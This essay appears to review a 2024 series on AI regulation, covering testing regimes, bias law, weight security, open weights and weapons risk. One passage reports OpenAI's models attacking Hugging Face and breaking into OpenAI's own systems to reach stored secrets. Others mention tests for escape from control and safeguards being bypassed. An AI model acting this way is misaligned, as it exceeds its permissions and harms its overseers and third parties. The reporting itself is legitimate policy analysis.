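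China has gone further and set pass marks. McKernon and Cheng wrote that they could not find the content or standards of China's mandatory security assessments, but China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, had published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* on 29 February 2024, almost three weeks before their post. Providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including discriminatory content. If human reviewers check a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. These questions mostly test what a model says, which is much easier to grade than whether it could copy itself or help with an attack, so the bottleneck McKernon and Cheng describe applies mainly to tests for catastrophic risk.

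Their account of the EU draft needs a larger correction. They write that high-risk systems must undergo a third-party "conformity assessment" before release, and that powerful general-purpose models must do the same. (They also write, just before this, that developers may assess and certify their own models.) Under the final Act, the rules differ by type of system:

- Providers of most high-risk systems, including those for hiring, education and credit scoring, assess themselves.
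- Providers of biometric systems need an outside assessor unless they fully apply recognised standards.
- AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows the rules for that product, which often require an outside assessor.
- General-purpose models do not undergo conformity assessment at all, even if they pose systemic risk.

Outside testing of the most powerful models is instead part of the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions if, for example, a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The post greatly overstates how much independent testing European law requires.

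### Governments as testers

McKernon and Cheng doubted that regulators could develop safety tests, since they were short of money, staff and technical expertise. They noted that the UK and the US were instead trying separate research institutes for AI safety, but these were less than a year old and still unproven.

The British institute's record since then is good evidence that a government can do this work. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023 and built its own tests in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and for signs that a model could escape human control. It has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security.

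But UK AISI is not a regulator and cannot block a release. It depends on companies for access to unreleased models, and it acknowledges that it often cannot fine-tune them (train them further), so it may underestimate what they can do. The British example only partly answers McKernon and Cheng's doubt, which was about regulators, because the government acquired the expertise by setting up a new body outside the regulatory agencies.

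The American institute has been less stable. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff have begun reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). McKernon and Cheng worried about the laboratories' conflicts of interest but did not discuss political pressure on government testers.

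American agencies are still building tests. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would grade models in selected areas using exclusive data. Keeping test data private makes it harder for developers to train models on the answers.

President Trump's June 2026 order also asks companies to give the US government previews of powerful new models before release, and the administration settled the details in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Lawfare reports that the government can have access for up to 30 days before release. The framework is formally voluntary, but the government had just made Anthropic withdraw two models, so it could expect companies to cooperate.

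The administration had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and in November 2026 it was refusing to release information about it (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The government gets earlier access to models than the 2023 Executive Order guaranteed, but outsiders can't tell which tests it runs or what result would delay a release.

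### Evaluators inside the companies

The argument that laboratories should not judge the safety of their own models has held up well. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, downgraded it in 2024 and removed it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects releases. There may be good technical reasons for both decisions, since replication matters less if a model lacks other dangerous abilities. But the companies were able to relax these rules without anyone's permission, over the same period in which their models became much better at replication.

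McKernon and Cheng wrote that METR was arguably the only reputable third party developing safety audits of frontier models, apart from those focused on alignment. This overstated METR's role. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR explains that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and calls its work on them "informal pilots". Its priority was to develop methods that any evaluator could use.

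Independent evaluators now have much better access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The two laboratories have partly done what McKernon and Cheng asked for, more than two years before the pair's deadline.

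Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access but overstates their power, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can order changes. METR can only publish, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. METR's capacity is also limited. It says that a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks and that it cannot promise to cover every notable release.

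Some people concerned about extinction from AI think this approach is a mistake. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that evaluations, a flagship project of the AI safety community, ended up helping the AI companies. The objection is strongest when a company chooses its evaluator, agrees the scope and has no duty to act on the findings, because it can then point to outside scrutiny while releasing whatever it likes. It is a much weaker argument against testing itself, since a regulator with the power to stop a release would still need evidence. McKernon and Cheng expected legislators to demand third-party tests as models improved. So far, testers have had the most extensive access under agreements that the companies can write and revise.

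### Proving bias in an algorithm

Bias should be easier to test for than catastrophic risk because it appears in decisions that companies make every day. Cheng and McKernon argue that, "given access", bias is also substantially easier to prove in an algorithm than in a human employer. An investigator could submit the same CV to an algorithm thousands of times, changing only the applicant's name or sex, and compare the scores, but couldn't repeat a decision that many times with a human manager.

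They contrast this with the *McDonnell Douglas* framework, which American courts use for workplace discrimination. Under it, an employee has to show that the employer's stated reason was a pretext, often by finding a comparable colleague who was treated better. Convergence Analysis expects a case about an algorithm to rest on statistical analysis instead.

The contrast between human and algorithmic decisions is partly a contrast between two kinds of legal claim. *McDonnell Douglas* concerns intentional discrimination. American law also recognises "disparate impact", in which a neutral practice harms one group more than another, and employees can already use statistics to bring such a claim against human decisions. If a claim requires intent, it may be harder to bring against an algorithm than against a person. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard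 Law Review, raises the question of whose intent would count: that of the people whose past decisions supplied the data, the developers or the users.

Even after an employee proves unequal results, the employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* reports scholars' concern that AI makes this defence easier, because developers design these systems to predict a legitimate goal such as job performance. The employee could still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative, but that gets harder as AI becomes the normal way to hire.

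Cheng and McKernon's best-known example is a hiring algorithm that, they write, Amazon made neutral to phrases such as "women's chess club captain", but that still favoured words men used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". They call this an Amazon study, but the public learned of it from a 2018 Reuters investigation, after Amazon had abandoned the tool. This is relevant to their condition about access, because Amazon's engineers could inspect the algorithm but a rejected applicant would have had no way to find the problem.

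Access is just as uneven in lawsuits. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies hiring software, in February 2023, after applying for more than a hundred jobs through its system without getting any. Mobley claimed discrimination by race, age and disability, but couldn't run test applications through Workday's software. The evidence was indirect. For example, one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after the application. In July 2024 the judge let much of the case proceed and ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who used its software.

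Plaintiffs in American courts can demand documents and data from the other side, but usually only after a case survives a motion to dismiss. Mobley waited more than a year to reach that stage. Even then, companies may resist by claiming that information about their training data is a trade secret. Cheng and McKernon's condition therefore fails at the start of a case, when plaintiffs most need it to hold.

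### Who decides how much bias is too much

Even with full access, an investigator would need to know what to measure. Cheng and McKernon found no established practice or precedent for this. They asked whether developers would have to remove phrases such as "Girls Who Code" from their data.

They overlooked a partial answer in American employment law, the "four-fifths rule". Regulators have traditionally treated it as evidence of discrimination when an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the group with the highest rate. A system that accepts 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women fails, because the women's rate is only 60% of the men's. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law, applied the rule to hiring algorithms in guidance from May 2023. But it is a rule of thumb that doesn't account for whether the applicants were equally qualified.

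A single accepted measure of discrimination may also be impossible, as Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Suppose a court uses software to predict who will reoffend. In group A, 50 of 100 people will reoffend, and in group B, 20 of 100. In both groups, the software flags 80% of future reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who would not reoffend (20%), and only four of the 80 in group B (5%). People who would not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be flagged if they are in group A. When the underlying rates differ, imperfect software cannot equalise all three measures at once, so somebody has to choose between them.

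Cheng and McKernon expected American courts to make that choice. They forecast that class actions over high-risk algorithms would begin within five years and lead a court to create one or more standard frameworks for evaluating bias. Such suits had already begun when they published the post. Mobley had filed his proposed class action more than a year earlier, and renters had brought another against SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, in 2022.

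The second part remains open until April 2029, but the cases so far give it little support. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million. The ruling in *Mobley v. Workday* deals with who can be liable and leaves open how much bias is unlawful. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which rejected applicants over 40 can choose to join, but did not decide whether the software was biased.

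A government lawsuit came closer to producing a measure. In 2022 the US sued Meta because its algorithms showed housing adverts disproportionately to people of particular races. Meta settled and agreed to add a second algorithm that rebalances the audience for each advert. The settlement set numerical targets for the remaining gap, but they apply only to Meta's advertising.

Legislators have been more active than Cheng and McKernon's forecast implies. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* surveys 75 state and federal bills on AI discrimination in civil matters and finds that more than 80% regulate a system's outputs, for example by requiring companies to test or audit them. Colorado passed the most prominent of these laws in May 2024, six weeks after the post. As enacted, it required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination,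 and it required most users to assess their systems every year. It set no numerical limit on bias, and only the state's attorney general could enforce it, so it offered no new basis for class actions. In August 2025, legislators could not agree on amendments and postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give the lowest possible priority to discrimination claims based on unequal results, although the statutes behind those claims remain in force. Private plaintiffs can still bring such cases, but they are less likely to get help from federal investigators, who can demand a company's data without first winning a court ruling.

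## Protecting model weights, open release and weapons risks

The remaining three posts are about who can get access to dangerous AI capabilities. A thief can steal a model its developer meant to keep secret, anyone can download a model its developer has published, and a customer can ask a model for help with a weapon.

### What laboratories have to lose

In the cybersecurity post, Convergence Analysis lists four things that an AI laboratory may lose:

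- user data, which would break privacy law and cost it customers' trust;
- model weights, which would let outsiders run the model beyond the developer's control;
- code, which would show competitors its technical decisions; and
- training data, which competitors could use to improve their own models.

Governments want the same things protected for other reasons. They worry that foreign rivals will benefit, and regulating the developer of a closed model works only as long as nobody else has a copy. Cheng and McKernon conclude that the incentives of governments and laboratories are well aligned. Leading laboratories already have large security teams and valuable secrets to protect, so mandatory rules would probably change little.

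But laboratories and governments can both want model weights protected to different degrees. A company has reason to pay for security only up to the losses it expects to avoid. As an invented example, suppose a measure costs $60 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 5%. If a theft would cost the laboratory $500 million, the measure saves it an average of $25 million a year, less than the measure costs. If the theft would also cause $2 billion in losses for everyone else, the average total saving is $125 million a year, about twice the cost. The laboratory will underspend whenever outsiders bear much of the harm.

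Outsiders probably bear much of the harm when model weights are stolen. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that a theft could erase years of a country's technological lead as well as damage the developer's business. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage points out that if the public never learns of a hack, users and national security may suffer while the company loses neither money nor reputation. Strict security also slows research and product launches, so a company that tightens it alone falls behind its competitors.

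Security at AI laboratories fits this account better than Cheng and McKernon's. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an EA Forum post, puts most laboratories at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale. Stopping the most capable states requires level 5, which could take five years of research and development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that some developers have made no public security commitments, and that companies lack governments' classified intelligence on threats. Even a laboratory with perfect incentives might therefore need government help.

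The loss of code and research ideas matters to the public too, though Cheng and McKernon's list treats it as mainly a commercial problem for laboratories. According to RAND, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8), so a rival that stole a few years' worth of ideas could do much more with the same chips.

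### The forecast of a breach

Cheng and McKernon thought it "highly likely" that a prominent laboratory would soon suffer a data breach involving a frontier model. They gave no date and did not say what would count as such a breach.

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code from Claude Code, its programming tool (Fortune, 2026). The company blamed human error and did not consider it a security breach. In April, a small group gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking abilities, on the same day the company announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location partly from information that other hackers had stolen from a training company (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI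 model* adds that Anthropic found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

The forecast therefore came true within about two years if unauthorised use of a model counts. The group got access to Mythos but apparently not its weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025.

Two other events do not fit the threats in the post. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting the capabilities of American models on an industrial scale, according to International Business Times UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026). A company can do this without breaking into anything, by training its own model on another model's answers. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, they also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets,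 according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Cheng and McKernon considered attacks on a laboratory by outsiders, but not by its own models.

### Security duties in law

Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The voluntary code of practice partly specifies what this means by requiring signatories to set a goal of protecting against at least insiders and non-state attackers, which is well short of level 5. The code also waives its security commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

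California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but sets no minimum standard. It counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. The federal duty to report on security ended when the 2023 Executive Order was revoked.

Cheng and McKernon were probably right that such rules would change little, but mainly because lawmakers let companies decide how much security to provide. They also expected governments to lack the skill to audit a frontier lab, which is a better argument against detailed rules than the one about companies' incentives. War on the Rocks (2025) argues that transparency cannot solve this problem and that governments should treat the labs as strategic national assets.

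Governments could also make laboratories pay for the damage after a breach. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) compares that approach, familiar from information security, with safety rules imposed in advance. Liability would correct laboratories' incentives if courts could identify every breach and value the harm, but a theft that nobody discovers leads to no lawsuit. Rules imposed in advance avoid this problem.

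### The case for and against open weights

Some developers publish their model weights, while others try to protect them. McKernon and Cheng distinguish open weights, which let anyone run and adapt a model, from full open source, which also includes the code, the training data and a free licence. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 but withheld the original data and training code.

They write that outsiders with only the weights cannot meaningfully improve or analyse such a model. That is too strong, because researchers routinely do both. But outsiders cannot reproduce the training or check what the model learned from.

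In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma divide AI into eight components, from computing power to the people involved, each of which can be more or less open. They criticise policymakers for treating openness as a choice between open and closed. McKernon and Cheng had already called openness a spectrum, but they treat "open-source models" as a single class when they summarise the law.

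The main argument for restricting open release is that people who download a model's weights can remove its safety training at little cost. The developer can't recall those copies, whereas it can correct a model on its own servers or cut off a customer. McKernon and Cheng infer that the possible harm from open models will grow as they become more capable.

Supporters of openness reply that secrecy also has risks. McKernon and Cheng quote a Mozilla statement with more than 1,800 signatories, which argues that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They also report the worry that closed development will leave the power and wealth from AI in a few hands. Microsoft (2026) makes a similar case in an open letter, adding that a few closed models create single points of failure and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The Hugging Face incident supports the last point. International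 Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that GLM 5.2, from Z.ai, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models, helped contain the attack.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concedes that current safeguards are easy to remove but argues that restricting open weights addresses the wrong problem, because closed models are vulnerable too. This weakens the case for restriction less than it might seem, because the developer of a closed model can watch for abuse and respond, while the developer of an open one has to rely on safeguards built into the weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as still unreliable.

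McKernon and Cheng also present a middle position, structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights and controls how people use the model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes such an arrangement, with both names referring to the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

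Structured access lets defenders use capabilities that would be dangerous to release publicly. But it works only if the developer's security holds, and the April break-in came through a contractor on the first day. It also lets a private company decide who counts as a defender, so it does little to reduce the concentration of power.

McKernon and Cheng conclude that "no one agrees on the right balance," and they do not propose one. This describes the debate fairly, but their premises support a more definite view. If the danger grows with a model's capability, there is little reason to restrict weak models and much more reason to restrict the strongest. The dispute is then about where to draw the line and who should draw it. The answer also depends on what is already public, since releasing a model adds little risk if people can already download an equally capable one.

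### How the law treats open models

Convergence Analysis found that the EU treated open models favourably, while China's rules from 2019 to 2023 did not mention them. It was right about the EU, but its explanation is confused. McKernon and Cheng write that the EU's exemptions do not apply to foundation models such as the one behind ChatGPT, then list exemptions for that class of model. Under the final EU AI Act, developers of free and open-source general-purpose models do not have to prepare technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still summarise the training content and adopt a copyright policy.

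They also write that the Act mentions only the benefits of openness. But they cite a passage that calls early notification especially important for open models. The Act's reason is that compliance is harder to secure after release.

McKernon and Cheng wondered whether Llama 2 would count as open source in the EU, since its source code was not public. The licence is the more likely obstacle, because it required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission from Meta. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences with such limits.

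In the US, the 2023 Executive Order commissioned a study of open weights. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency published it in July 2024 and recommended monitoring the risks without restricting releases for now.

The question has become more urgent because open models are now so capable. Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate that open models trailed the best closed models by only three months on average. The best open models now come from China and remain some months behind. If the estimate is about right, a closed laboratory's safeguards give the world only a few months before similar capabilities can be downloaded.

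*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes how Moonshot's release of the open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026 added to the dispute in Washington. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes a ban on Chinese open models, arguing that it would invite retaliation and weaken American companies' incentive to innovate. A ban might reduce American businesses' dependence on Chinese software, but it would do little to stop criminals from downloading the models.

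The Chinese government could do more by acting before models are released. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

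Under the draft, exports of open-source technology would go through simplified licensing, which gives officials some control over future releases but leaves existing ones alone. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). China's rules now address open models, although the commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable.

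### Weapons and the evidence for alarm

In the post on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, McKernon calls current and upcoming regulation "wholly insufficient" for the scale of the risk. Neither the EU nor China had specific binding requirements for models that could help someone make such weapons, and the 2023 US Executive Order mostly commissioned studies. McKernon also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Without screening, AI could plausibly contribute to the release of an unprecedented pandemic pathogen within a decade.

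The post is inconsistent about how much AI had already increased the danger. In the analysis, Convergence Analysis describes AI as "demonstrably already capable" of lowering the barrier to making biological and chemical weapons. Earlier in the post, McKernon and Cheng call these risks unlikely with current language models and cite two studies, by RAND and OpenAI, that found the models no more useful for misuse than an internet search.

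One way to reconcile the two statements is to read the stronger one as a claim about specialised scientific software. The post's main example is an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery program to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, and it proposed thousands of potentially deadly molecules. McKernon and Cheng attribute the experiment to a Swiss federal institute, but Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, ran it for a conference that the institute organised, and one of the institute's scientists was a co-author. They also confuse the program with a separate model that other researchers had trained to find antibiotics.

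The experiment is weak evidence about non-experts because the researchers were specialists with their own software. Nobody made the molecules, and designing a substance is only one step towards a weapon, so "demonstrably" was too strong in 2024. But the RAND and OpenAI studies did not prove that language models gave no help. OpenAI's participants did slightly better with GPT-4, though the difference was too small to rule out chance.

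The evidence for concern has since grown stronger. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts on its questions about solving laboratory problems.

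However, good answers do not necessarily make a novice competent in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks. Those with language models were no more likely to complete the series than those with only the internet, although they did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, so the result may not hold for current models.

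Regulators have also acted, though unevenly. The EU's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is binding, and signatories to the code of practice must always examine four risks, including CBRN. McKernon noticed the draft Act's mention of these hazards but understated what the general duty could require. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with CBRN weapons. China has addressed such misuse in a non-binding safety framework. The US framework for screening DNA orders applied only to federally funded research, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

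"Wholly insufficient" is therefore too strong for the EU today, but a large gap remains. Most of these rules depend on the developer being able to keep its safeguards in place, and an open-weight developer can't do that after release.

### Whether smaller disasters are useful warnings

The LessWrong user quiet_NaN, who wrote one of the two comments on the series there, questions whether preventing such harms matters much. quiet_NaN had expected to argue that human-level AI would be of little use to a nuclear weapons programme, but found the risk the post actually discusses, putting AI in charge of a reactor or a nuclear weapon, much more realistic. Presidents Biden and Xi addressed part of that risk in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

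quiet_NaN's argument is about priorities. If AI poses no risk of extinction, preventing smaller disasters is clearly good. If extinction is 90% likely, making today's systems safer achieves little, and it may remove warnings that would have made people stop. quiet_NaN compares this to a road that leads off a cliff, where potholes might make travellers turn back. But quiet_NaN still prefers to prevent the direct harm, and distrusts plans that accept a certain evil for a speculative benefit.

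The argument for tolerating potholes is hard to dismiss on numbers alone. Suppose an attack kills a million people. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, it would save more lives in expectation than it took if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points (1 million ÷ 8 billion). But if it raised that chance by the same amount, it would add another million expected deaths. Governments might respond by slowing AI development, or by moving it into secret military programmes and racing one another. The million deaths would be certain, but nobody can estimate the effect on extinction risk to a hundredth of a percentage point, or even be confident whether the risk would rise or fall.

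The argument also wrongly assumes that preventing smaller disasters does nothing to prevent extinction. Secure weights, tests for dangerous abilities and regulators who understand the technology would help prevent both. An incident can serve as a warning without killing anyone, as the break-in at Hugging Face did when it led to an EU investigation with no reported deaths. So quiet_NaN's preference for preventing the direct harm is the better policy, even for someone who thinks extinction is likely.
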